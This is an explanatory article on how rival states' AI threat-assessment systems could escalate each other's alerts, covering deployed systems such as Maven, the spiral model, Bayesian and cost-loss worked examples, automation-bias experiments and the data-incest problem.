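# Feedback loops between competing AI threat-assessment systems

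## What threat-assessment systems do and how two of them become linked

A threat-assessment system is software that uses intelligence and sensor data to estimate how likely a rival is to attack. The estimate is used by people or by other software. For decades, military analysts did this work by hand, comparing photographs, intercepted messages and agents' reports with lists of indicators, which are observable events treated as evidence that an attack is being prepared. Several countries now use machine learning for part of this work.

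Suppose two rivals both rely on such systems, and a forecast leads one side to raise its readiness (how quickly and fully its forces could fight). The other side's system can count that readiness as a sign of attack, and the other side's response then seems to confirm the first side's forecast.

This kind of feedback loop is still mostly hypothetical. There appears to be no public record, up to late November 2026, of two deployed AI systems raising each other's threat assessments. Governments would have good reason to keep such a case secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened. The available evidence is indirect. It consists of theory about how states and forecasts interact, history from before AI (above all RYAN, a Soviet programme of the 1980s to detect preparations for a nuclear attack), experiments in which language models play through simulated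 crises, and measurements of how non-military algorithms react to one another.

### Inputs, outputs and users

Threat-assessment systems analyze whatever a state can collect about its rival, including satellite images, drone video, radar tracks, intercepted communications, the movements of ships and aircraft, and news and social media. This is far too much for people to review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources for its version of Maven, the system CSIS describes.

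Threat-assessment systems produce several kinds of output, the most basic of which is an alert. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the US body that analyses satellite imagery, states in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its AI sends "tip-off and alerts to systems, collectors and analysts". Because the recipients include other systems, one program's output can become another's input before any person has looked at it. Some systems go further and estimate the probability that an event will occur. Some also propose a response. CSIS reports that in public demonstrations of Maven, a user picks a target that the software has found and compares the aircraft or weapons available to strike it.

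An analyst checks an alert, a commander may move forces in response, and a political leader may hear a summary that omits most of the detail. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the geospatial agency, told Defense One that his people look for corroboration before they brief a commander or the president on a possible threat (*AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats*, 2025).

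### What is in use in late 2026

Maven is the best documented system. The US government owns the platform, and the data-analytics company Palantir develops it. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* (U.S. Army) describes a tool that processes battlefield data, including imagery and video, to improve awareness and speed up decisions. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and over 100,000 in September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). He linked the growth to the war with Iran. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves, in October. NATO has had it since March 2025, according to *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (Il Foglio, 2026).

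Defence officials also told Terrill's outlet and others that Maven helped them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the Iran campaign. The officials' own figures measure pace, but not how often the software picked out the wrong target.

In May 2025 Defense One reported that Maven mainly found targets, which is a different task from warning of an attack. Whitworth described warning as the next step, with models that would detect an enemy truck where nobody expected one, or a weapons plant that had suddenly become very busy or very quiet. His agency's other large programme, ASPEN, is closer to a full threat-assessment system. The agency says ASPEN will establish a rival's normal behaviour and then anticipate events early enough to give warning. This is an aim of a five-year effort that began in 2023, and the agency has published no results that would let outsiders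 judge it.

Evidence that any AI system can forecast an attack well is thinner still. For *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) reviewed the research and interviewed British and American officials who produce or use forecasts of conflict. They found no system that could reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, and intelligence services used AI for particular jobs but had not adopted it on a large scale. The main reasons were that wars are rare, so there is little data to train on, and that individual leaders' decisions are hard to model even with good secret intelligence. They also mention reported successes, including the US military's Raven Sentry, which predicted Taliban attacks in Afghanistan. But insurgent attacks, unlike surprise attacks by a major power, happen often enough to leave a pattern. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a survey from Harvard's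 Belfer Center, likewise treats AI that predicts military engagements as a future possibility. The findings of Balakrishnan and colleagues date from April 2025, before much of Maven's expansion, and cannot rule out better classified systems.

In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, announced an AI strategy that includes Project Grant, whose stated purpose is to move deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". The Pentagon has not made public what this means in practice. An older tool is more relevant to the feedback loop. In December 2021 VOA carried a report that the US command in the Pacific had software to calculate "strategic friction" from events since early 2020, so planners could predict whether an American action would provoke an outsized Chinese reaction. A working tool of this kind would estimate the later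 steps of the loop before the first step had consequences.

Less public evidence is available about China's systems. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. Several were for software that uses news, social media and business data to forecast events, including social unrest and political tension, and one described a tool for "predicting the future direction of such events". Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that they were for experiments. They show what the PLA wanted to buy, not what it now operates. *China touts AI 'brain' to speed up satellite targeting* (Kong, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have built an AI agent that speeds up the analysis of satellite images without human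 help. This is also weak evidence about what the PLA has in service, because it relies on a research team's description of its own prototype.

There is more evidence about how data is collected. The US Space Force says China's military has access to more than 510 satellites suited to surveillance and reconnaissance, according to Mint's *China closes the satellite gap in space race with the US*. MizarVision, a Chinese AI start-up, has published analysed satellite images of American forces. A June image marked the aircraft carrier Abraham Lincoln and its planes in the Gulf of Oman, according to Asia Today's *중국 위성 전력 10년 새 6배...미 항모·전투기 킬체인에 노출*. The US had sanctioned the company in May, saying its images could help Iran attack US forces.

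Other states also have AI in service. Probasco and colleagues list Israel's Lavender and Gospel and Ukraine's Delta as examples of decision support, and the Belfer Center describes the two Israeli systems as tools for precision targeting. An article on the mainland Chinese portal China.com, *1000多万元人民币，台湾就想让AI看清解放军动态？* (2026), claims that Taiwan's armed forces plan to spend a little over ten million yuan on AI that finds warships in satellite images.

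Public evidence suggests that the American side widely uses AI to detect and sort a rival's military activity, and that such AI is at least available on the Chinese side. AI that estimates the probability of an attack appears to be mostly an ambition. A feedback loop can form without such estimates, since a person can turn an alert about unusual activity into a judgement about whether an attack is likely.

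### The loop in four steps

Call the two rivals A and B, and suppose that neither is planning to attack.

1. A's threat-assessment system raises its estimate that B is preparing an attack.
2. A raises its readiness as a precaution. It may recall crews from leave, disperse its aircraft or arm some of its weapons.
3. B's sensors pick up the crews and the aircraft, and B's system counts them as indicators that A is preparing an attack.
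4. B raises its own readiness in response. A's sensors pick that up in turn, and A's system counts it as a further indicator of the attack it had forecast.

The fourth step feeds into the first, so the cycle can repeat from a higher estimate. No one in this account has acted foolishly, and no component has failed. The original forecast may have been a reasonable reading of poor data.

The chain can also fail to close, and presumably it usually does. A may decide that a small rise in the estimate doesn't warrant a response. B may miss the movements, or see them and guess correctly that A is nervous. People are also involved between the links. CSIS, for example, describes human analysts who review the labels that Maven's AI produces. The strength of each link has to be argued separately. MizarVision's pictures make the detection half of step 3 look easy, but there is no public evidence that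 a Chinese system has drawn conclusions about an American attack from images like these.

*AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, describes nearly the whole sequence, with people doing most of the interpreting. Phua starts from China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, which governments in the region could plausibly read as political signalling, coercion or preparation for war. He points out that taking a precaution requires less confidence than interpreting what is going on. Leaders may therefore act first and then respond to "reactions triggered by their own measures". Phua says the 2024 exercises were not an AI crisis. He reasons about where AI would enter such a sequence and gives no data on how often it occurs.

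### The security dilemma and the spiral model

The reasoning is much older than the software. International relations scholars speak of a security dilemma when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, whatever the first state intends. The political scientist Robert Jervis built on this in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), which describes what he called the spiral model. In this model, two states want only security. Each knows that its own preparations are defensive and assumes that its rival knows this too. When the rival arms in reply, each state overlooks the possibility that the rival is frightened and concludes that it is hostile. Because both states reason this way, both end up more heavily armed and more afraid than when they began. Jervis contrasted this with the deterrence model, in which the rival really is aggressive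 and restraint invites an attack. The two models imply opposite policies, and a government in a crisis may not know which one applies.

That uncertainty is the main limit on this account of the loop. The four steps above assume the spiral case. If B is preparing to attack, A's higher readiness is prudent, B's movements are real evidence of a threat, and a remedy that makes A slower to react would do harm.

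### What automated assessment could change

Automation could alter the old problem in at least four respects. The claims about each are largely theoretical.

Speed worries strategists most. *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. In one of them, two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to 90 seconds or less. This is one side's projection about the other and isn't based on measurement. It could still influence events, because B prepares for the speed it believes A has. But faster detection can also give leaders more time to think, such as an extra day if an alert arrives a day earlier, and Balakrishnan and colleagues favour AI in warning for this reason. The effect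 therefore depends largely on whether governments use the time saved to check the alert or to act sooner.

A system that watches more of a rival's territory can find evidence of peaceful intent that a small staff would have missed, but it also encounters more coincidences that look suspicious. In a hypothetical case, software monitors 200 independent feeds, each with a 1% chance per day of flagging something odd but harmless. The chance of at least one false flag on a given day is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. A staff that checked five such feeds would get at least one on about 5% of days. Designers can require stronger evidence before the system issues an alert, but it will then miss more real preparations.

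Opacity affects both governments. Balakrishnan and colleagues note that assessments by human analysts are easy to explain and leave a clear line of responsibility. A leader who receives a score from a complex model may not be able to find out which observations produced it. The rival knows even less, so if A wants to reassure B, it has to guess what B's software treats as threatening. Probasco and colleagues similarly conclude from the Chinese tenders that an adversary that relies on AI to interpret world events may not understand a signal as its sender intended, and that established methods of controlling escalation may stop working.

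Retraining means adjusting a model with new data after it has gone into service. Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend retraining warning models continuously, which is usually sound practice because a model fitted to old behaviour becomes outdated. In a crisis, however, the new data would include B's reactions to A's moves. A model that does not record what A did beforehand could come to treat those reactions as B's unprompted behaviour before an attack. It is not publicly known whether any military retrains a warning model during a crisis.

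### A running example

To follow the loop in numbers one needs a rule for changing an estimate when evidence comes in. Bayes' rule is the standard one. The probability before the evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

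The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if an attack is planned than if it is not. A ratio of 1 leaves the estimate unchanged, because the evidence is equally probable either way. A ratio below 1 lowers the estimate.

All the numbers in this example are invented. A estimates a 1% chance that B is preparing an attack, which is odds of 1 to 99. Then one of A's sensors returns an ambiguous reading, perhaps heavier traffic than usual at an airbase. The reading has a likelihood ratio of 3, so the odds become 3 to 99, or 1 to 33, and the probability rises to 1/34, about 2.9%.

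To do the same calculation with whole cases, suppose there are 10,000 occasions like this one, and an attack is in preparation on 100 of them. If the reading appears in 30% of cases where an attack is in preparation and in 10% of cases where none is, it appears on 30 of those 100 occasions and on 990 of the other 9,900. A therefore gets the reading 1,020 times, and an attack is in preparation in 30 of those cases. The reading almost triples the estimated probability of an attack, from 1% to about 2.9%, but about 97% of such readings are still false alarms.

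A can measure how often B's airbase is busy in peacetime, which is the sort of question ASPEN's baselines of normal behaviour are meant to answer. The other half of the likelihood ratio, how often the base would be busy before an attack, is much harder to know, and is close to guesswork when B has never launched one. The same reading would put A's estimate of the chance of an attack at 9.2% if the true ratio were 10, and should not have changed the estimate if the ratio were 1.

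When another reading arrives, A applies the rule again with 2.9% as the new prior. The second calculation is sound only if its likelihood ratio accounts for all the information A already has, including what A's own forces have done since the first reading.

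## From a forecast to higher readiness

A now puts the chance that B is preparing an attack at 2.9%. Even at that low probability, A may have good reason to raise its readiness, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. The precaution is a small burden compared with the loss it could prevent.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for decisions of this kind. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, traces it to the early twentieth century and derives it as follows. A precaution costs C, whether or not the bad event happens. Without the precaution, the event causes a loss L, and if the event doesn't happen there is nothing to pay. Suppose the forecast gives the event a probability p. Over many such occasions, taking the precaution costs C each time, while going without it costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice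 when C is less than pL, or

p > C / L

C/L is called the cost-loss ratio. Richardson assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. Higher readiness would not prevent all the damage from an attack, so for A, L has to be the part of the loss that readiness would prevent.

Suppose A has two levels of alert, again with invented numbers. In the first, A recalls crews from leave and moves some aircraft to other airfields. A loses 1 unit by doing this but would avoid a loss of 50 if B attacked, so the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. In the second, A also arms aircraft and disperses those not yet moved. A loses 5 units by doing this but would avoid a further loss of 50, so the threshold is 5/50, or 10%. A's estimate of 2.9% is between the two thresholds, so A orders the first alert but not the second.

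Counting the cases in the earlier example gives the same answer. A receives the ambiguous reading on 1,020 occasions, and B is preparing an attack on 30 of them. Ordering the first alert every time costs 1,020 and avoids losses of 1,500, a net gain of 480 even though 990 of the alerts were unnecessary. Ordering the second alert every time would cost 5,100 and avoid only another 1,500.

The decision is not very sensitive to the likelihood ratio, which was close to guesswork. Any ratio from just over 2 to just under 11 would put A's estimate between the two thresholds and lead to the same order. The prior matters more. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, gives a general condition for when acting on a warning is cheaper, on average, than never acting. In the terms used here, with s as the prior, it is

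likelihood ratio > C / (L − C) × (1 − s) / s

A's reading has a likelihood ratio of 3. With A's prior of 1%, a ratio above 2.02 is enough to justify the first alert. If the prior were 0.1%, the ratio would have to be above 20, and the same reading would not justify the alert. The case for preparing visibly against an unlikely attack therefore depends heavily on the attack's prior probability.

### Where the rule fits a military alert badly

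Richardson collects cost-loss ratios from civilian life: 0.02 to 0.05 for fruit growers, 0.01 to 0.12 for airlines deciding how much fuel to load, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. A's two thresholds are in the same range, but this doesn't make them realistic. There appears to be no public estimate of the ratio for a military alert.

The rule also assumes that the user cares only about average costs over the long run. A government may care far more about avoiding a single catastrophe, such as a surprise attack. Stephenson simulated months of daily warnings about an event that occurs on one day in 30, with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1. Average losses were lowest when the system gave false alarms on about 8% of the days without an event. Minimizing the worst monthly losses required a false-alarm rate of about 23%. A government focused on avoiding catastrophe would similarly accept more needless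 alerts than the rule recommends.

Another assumption is that the probabilities are reliable, so that events forecast at 3% happen about 3% of the time. Weather forecasters can check this against thousands of days and correct their figures. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on an AI weather model, uses the cost-loss rule to work out what the model's forecasts are worth to different users. Nobody can check and correct forecasts of war between major powers in this way, because there have been too few such wars.

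Many threat-assessment systems give an alert instead of a probability. Somebody has to choose the probability that triggers the alert, and the right choice depends on the user's costs and losses. Richardson found that a yes-or-no forecast of rain five days ahead did not benefit users with a cost-loss ratio below 0.2. These users needed to act on smaller probabilities than the forecast could show. A commander who sees only an alert may be relying on a threshold that an engineer set for some other purpose.

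The most important difference from the weather case is that an alert might make B more likely to attack, whereas covering an orchard doesn't make frost more likely. At 2.9%, A's first alert avoids an expected loss of 1.47 at a cost of 1, a gain of 0.47. Suppose A would lose 100 in a war even with its forces ready. If the alert raised the chance of war by half a percentage point, A's expected loss would rise by 0.5, which is more than the gain. A planner who leaves B's reaction out of C will therefore order some alerts that make A less safe.

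### Why precautions come before understanding

In his RSIS commentary of June 2026, Dennis Phua points out that acting takes less confidence than interpreting. The gap between A's 2.9% estimate of the chance of attack and its 2% threshold for action helps to explain why. An analyst would presumably want far more than 50% confidence before telling a leader that B is preparing an attack, but the first alert requires only 2%.

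Phua's main concern is that AI speeds up analysis much more than it speeds up leaders' deliberation. Software can classify patterns and suggest responses within seconds, but leaders need time to judge the rival's intentions, weigh other explanations and consult allies. Meanwhile they may decide that doing nothing is riskier than a limited precaution. Phua concludes that reliable software and responsible operators do not remove the pressure to act early, though he accepts that delay can be dangerous in some crises.

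He cites two occasions when leaders received a warning but did not strike: a false Soviet missile warning in 1983, and a 1995 Norwegian rocket launch that Russian leaders had to assess as a possible threat. These cases are reassuring about nuclear retaliation, which has an extremely high threshold. They are much less informative about minor precautions, which the first step of the loop requires.

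### Alert levels and what a rival can see

The United States grades the readiness of its forces by defence readiness condition (DEFCON), from DEFCON 5, normal peacetime readiness, to DEFCON 1, the maximum. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Strategic Air Command, which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2. It sent bombers to civilian airfields and kept others in the air around the clock. In October 1973 the United States moved its forces worldwide to DEFCON 3, partly so that Soviet leaders would notice and be deterred from sending troops to the Middle East.

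A single readiness level covers many separate steps, some of which a rival can hardly detect. Phua proposes that governments distinguish between internal alerts, reversible readiness, visible movements, public signals and commitments to allies. The table applies similar distinctions to some typical steps. Its entries are rough judgements because much depends on the place and the crisis.

| Step | Visible to the rival? | Reversible? | Provocative? |
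|---|---|---|---|
| Put more analysts on duty | Hardly | At once | Little |
| Recall crews from leave | Partly | Within days | Somewhat |
| Move aircraft to other airfields | Yes, from satellites | Within days | Somewhat |
| Arm aircraft | Sometimes | Within hours or days | Very |
| Keep armed bombers in the air | Yes, on radar | Within hours | Very |
| Promise support to an ally | Yes, if public | With difficulty | Depends on the wording |

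The cost-loss rule does not account for how these steps look to B. Recalling crews and moving aircraft may be inexpensive enough to justify at 2.9%, but B can observe both. Even gathering more information can be provocative. Phua points out that a rival may take additional surveillance as a search for targets.

Raising readiness is also only partly reversible. Aircraft can return to their home base in a day or two, but B will still know that they left. Bomber crews get tired and armed aircraft need maintenance, so a force that has stayed at high readiness for weeks may be less able to fight than when it started. Commanders who know this may feel pressure to either use the force or stand it down.

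### The person between the forecast and the order

In the systems described so far, a person gives the order to raise readiness, and that person may trust the software too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead people to act on bad advice, or to fail to act because the system gave no alert. An officer with this bias might treat A's 2.9% as a firm warning and order the second alert as well. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject software's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

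In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to such advice. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants had to identify whether pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds and only part of the aircraft visible. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

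Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But these figures count every changed answer, including those where good advice corrected a mistake, which is not automation bias.

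The harder rounds raised the rate by about 3 percentage points, which fits the idea that people under pressure rely more on advice. But these rounds combined less time with a worse view of the aircraft, so it's unclear how much of the increase, if any, came from time pressure.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a newer experiment that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compared their results with those of 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. Counting only trials in which the advice was wrong, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the estimated rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

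The cadets were also more responsive to what they heard about testing. They changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6% when told testing was still under way. This is sensible if the description is accurate. But extensive testing of a system that forecasts attacks by a major power would have to rely largely on simulations.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These figures probably overstate distrust. Their paper describes these as rates for advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but the cadets' rate is based on 516 trials, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9, or about 524). In many of those rounds, the advice must have agreed with a first answer that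 was already right, so a cadet who kept that answer was not rejecting the advice.

The experiment is some evidence that military training reduces automation bias, although the two surveys were three years apart and the cadets were better at the task from the start. It is less informative about warning, because participants in the easier rounds could check the advice against a picture, which isn't possible with a forecast of B's intentions. The experiment also could not measure what happens when a system gives no warning and people wrongly relax.

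Blame may push officials towards acting. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, an official inquiry recommended the removal of the head of military intelligence, and the chief of staff resigned. An official who fears losing their job weighs that loss as well as the national one. If that fear added 50 units to A's calculation, the threshold for the first alert would fall from 2% to 1%, which was A's estimate before the ambiguous reading arrived. However, Kahn and colleagues cite several psychological studies in which people blamed harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, which suggests that fear of blame may instead discourage action. Those studies concern ordinary moral judgements, and an official whose job is to give warning may be judged more harshly for staying silent. Direct evidence on how fear of blame affects military warning seems to be lacking.

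### When distrust of AI leads to caution

Michael Horowitz (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the risks of AI could make governments more careful. Militaries want their systems to work and leaders want to keep control of nuclear weapons, so they have reasons not to hand early warning to software they cannot fully test. On this view, many warnings about AI and nuclear war assume that states will ignore their own interests.

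Horowitz expects trust in a new technology to change over time. People may overestimate it at first, when automation bias is most dangerous. After accidents or disappointments, they may trust it less than it deserves. With more experience, their expectations should come closer to its real performance. He allows that individuals and organisations will differ, and says there is not yet enough evidence to show how AI will affect nuclear stability.

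A little too much distrust could be useful in missile warning, because officers would look for other evidence before believing an alarm. But Horowitz notes that it could also lead them to ignore software that had correctly identified a false warning. People who distrust a machine may still attack. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

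Automation bias is probably strongest when a system has done well in routine work and its users have only moderate knowledge of AI and little time or independent information. Users are probably more cautious when they know the system's limits, remember a recent failure, or face a decision that could start a nuclear war. Horowitz adds that a state confident it could retaliate after a nuclear attack has less reason to take risks with automation. A state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike may accept a faster but less reliable system.

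Caution of this kind will probably have less effect on precautions that are easy to take. Suppose A's commander thinks there is an even chance that the software's reading is worthless and the estimate should have stayed at 1%. Averaging 1% and 2.9% gives just under 2%, which is barely low enough to prevent the first alert. If the software's estimate had been 9.2%, the average would be 5.1%, and the commander would order the alert despite the same doubt. In the running example, the commander accepts the 2.9% estimate, and A's crews and aircraft begin to move.

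## How one side's readiness becomes the other side's evidence

B can see that A's crews have come back from leave and that some of A's aircraft have moved to other airfields, but it cannot see A's 2.9% estimate or the airbase reading behind it. How much this should worry B depends on how often countries take such steps when they are not planning an attack.

### Why defence and attack look alike

Aircraft parked together at one base are easy to destroy in a surprise attack, so a country that fears such an attack has good reason to disperse them. A country that plans to strike first has the same reason, because it expects retaliation. Both would also recall crews and arm aircraft, so a satellite image of dispersed aircraft doesn't show whether the country fears an attack or is planning one.

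Some preparations are easier to interpret than others. Minefields and fixed fortifications are of little use to an invader, whereas a country that only fears an air raid has no need to move bridging equipment to the border. Forces that can attack at short notice but are easy to destroy on the ground, such as bombers, are the hardest to interpret. Many of the steps that protect them, such as fuelling them and getting them into the air, also bring them closer to attacking.

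This kind of confusion predates satellites. *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2024), a review of economic models of conflict, cites Edward Grey's argument that each side's arms purchases before 1914 looked hostile to the other and led to an arms race. Grey was British foreign secretary when the war began, so he was not a neutral witness.

### The cybersecurity dilemma

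Purpose is even harder to judge in computer networks. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan argues that states have both offensive and defensive reasons to break into a rival's networks early. A targeted cyberattack takes long preparation because the attacker usually has to enter the system, study it and adapt code to it. A state that merely wants the option of attacking in a future war therefore has to break in during peacetime. But a state may also break in for defensive reasons, to find out what attacks its rival is planning.

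In the 2000s, the United States hacked Chinese hackers to improve its own defences, as Buchanan told Sebenius (2017). Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the National Security Agency got into computers that Chinese operators were using to launch intrusions. It learned who their past victims and future targets were and what tools they used. If Chinese officials had discovered the Americans there, they could not have verified that the purpose was defensive and would have had reason to worry about what the intruders might do next. Buchanan points out that the attacks that erased data at the oil company Aramco and at Sony required no more access than a defensive intrusion does.

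Threat-assessment systems could add to this problem because they need data about the rival. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) notes that governments can penetrate rival networks and provide warnings about an adversary's capabilities and intent. Suppose A's analysts break into the network at B's airbase to find out why it is so busy. If B catches them, it has another apparent sign of attack besides the dispersed aircraft, and A's forecast caused both.

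Scholars dispute how far the dilemma extends. The political scientist Joshua Rovner favours a sharp distinction between offence and defence in cyber operations. Buchanan replies in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* that the distinction is useful for writing doctrine but doesn't fit what governments' hackers do. Lohn's report also considers other scholars' proposition that cyber conflict has escalated within cyberspace but not yet beyond it. If they are right, an intrusion alone is probably a weak indicator of a military attack, though it might be a stronger one when the intruder's aircraft are dispersing at the same time.

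### The naive calculation

Now suppose that in the data B's system uses, a country goes on alert in 90% of cases where it is preparing an attack and in 10% of other periods. B's system therefore assigns A's alert a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9, and A's system uses the same ratio for alerts by B. Like A, B starts with an estimate of 1% and has thresholds of 2% for its first alert and 10% for its second.

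B starts with odds of 1 to 99. Multiplying by 9 gives odds of 1 to 11, a probability of 1/12. A then multiplies its own odds by 9 when it sees B's alert, and B multiplies by 9 again when A responds.

| Who updates | Evidence | Odds before | Odds after | New estimate | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A's first alert | 1 to 99 | 1 to 11 | 8.3% | First alert |
| A | B's first alert | 1 to 33 | 3 to 11 | 21.4% | Second alert |
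| B | A's second alert | 1 to 11 | 9 to 11 | 45% | Second alert |

Neither side is planning an attack. The only evidence from outside the exchange was the busy airbase, which justified an attack probability of no more than 2.9%. After three more updates, A estimates a more than 20% chance that B is preparing an attack, and B estimates a nearly 50% chance that A is.

### The corrected calculation

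B's move to 8.3% was reasonable, because B had not yet responded to A when A went on alert, and B's data suggested that peaceful countries seldom go on alert. A made the first mistake by using the 10% figure, which describes ordinary periods when A's forces were not on alert. A needed to know how often a peaceful B would go on alert after seeing A do so.

Suppose a peaceful B would respond this way 80% of the time. B's alert then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and A's odds rise only from 1:33 to 1.125:33. This puts A's estimate at 3.3%, well below its second threshold of 10%, so A does not order the second alert.

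Counting cases gives the same answer. A receives the ambiguous reading 1,020 times, and in 30 of those cases B is preparing an attack. B goes on alert in 27 of those 30 cases (90%) and in 792 of the 990 cases in which it is peaceful (80%). A therefore sees 819 alerts, of which 27 (3.3%) accompany real preparations. The naive calculation assumed that B would go on alert in only 99 of the 990 peaceful cases, so 27 of 126 alerts (21.4%) seemed to accompany real preparations.

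The loop stops here even though B's model is still naive, because A never orders the second alert that B would have counted at full value. Both sides remain on their first alert, with B's estimate at 8.3%. If B alone had made the correction, and a peaceful A would also respond 80% of the time, B's estimate would have risen from 8.3% to 9.3%, just below its second threshold. The loop would again have stopped, but only after A had armed its aircraft.

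The 80% is invented, but A does not need an exact figure to decide. A's estimate stays below 10% as long as a peaceful B would respond more than about 25% of the time. The 90% matters even less. Even if a B preparing an attack were certain to go on alert, A's estimate would still be only 3.6%.

The correction also affects A's estimate if B does not respond at all. The estimate would fall to 1.5%, and A could cancel its own alert. The naive model would lower the estimate to 0.3%, so it gives too much weight to reassuring evidence too.

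### Data incest

Engineers who combine data from several sensors have long faced a version of this problem. *Exploiting Structure for Optimal Multi-Agent Bayesian Decentralized Estimation* (Funk, Dagan and colleagues, 2023) describes double counting as data that circulates back to its sender. Some researchers call it data incest, including Vikram Krishnamurthy, an electrical engineer who has worked on the problem since at least 2003.

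*Online Reputation and Polling Systems* (Krishnamurthy and Hoiles, 2015) illustrates this feedback loop with restaurant ratings. A diner has a good meal and posts a high rating. A second diner, influenced by that rating, visits the restaurant and also rates it highly. The first diner sees the second rating, takes it as confirmation, and posts another high rating.

Suppose each meal has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the restaurant being good, and the diners start with even odds. Together the two meals justify odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second diner publishes those odds and the first multiplies them by the 3 from her own meal, she counts that meal twice and gets 27 to 1, or 96%.

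Krishnamurthy and Hoiles correct the error by giving each earlier estimate a weight, which depends only on who saw whose ratings. With even starting odds, the correct combination is

log-odds = sum of (weight × log-odds of each earlier estimate)

In the restaurant example, the first diner's earlier estimate has a weight of 0 and the second diner's has a weight of 1, because the second already includes the first. The calculation requires a complete map of who influenced whom. Some patterns of influence make an exact correction provably impossible for a person who sees only part of the map.

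The model resembles the exchange between A and B in that people see one another's actions but not the observations behind them. But both diners are judging the same restaurant, while A and B are judging each other's intentions. A sees B's reaction to its alert, not its own original airbase reading. A therefore cannot solve the problem by subtracting its earlier estimate, and has to work out how a peaceful B would react to that alert.

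Data incest in the strict sense can happen within one side. A's system might report the busy airbase to an ally, whose analysts repeat it in a bulletin that A's system reads. If the system treats the bulletin as a new observation with a ratio of 3, A's estimate rises from 2.9% to 8.3% although nobody has observed anything new. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Interpretable Models and Social Learning* (2024) describes a similar error among AI agents that publish their estimates at different times, where an agent can update a shared estimate without detecting that its own earlier observation is already part of it.

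An estimate that is too high is also harder to bring down. *Collaborative Bearing Estimation Using Set Membership Methods* (2023) explains that when sensors pass information back and forth, an overconfident estimate can dominate later ones and resist correction. In the running example, if B's estimate is 8.3%, evidence about 4.5 times more probable in peace than before an attack would bring it below B's 2% threshold. If the estimate is 45%, the evidence would have to be about 40 times more probable in peace.

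### Why a model may miss its own side's part

A may keep records of its own deployments in a different database from its data on B, and may keep some of those records secret from the people who built or run the system. There appears to be no public information on whether Maven, ASPEN or any similar system accounts for its own side's readiness when it assesses a rival's.

Secrecy can also mislead people who know about A's alert. The 80% figure assumes that B has noticed that alert. If A thinks there is only an even chance of this, it should expect a peaceful B to go on alert 45% of the time. The ratio for B's alert is then 2, and A's estimate is 5.7%. If A is sure that B has noticed nothing, the ratio is 9 again and the estimate is 21.4%. B's response will therefore alarm A most when A is wrongly sure that its own alert is secret.

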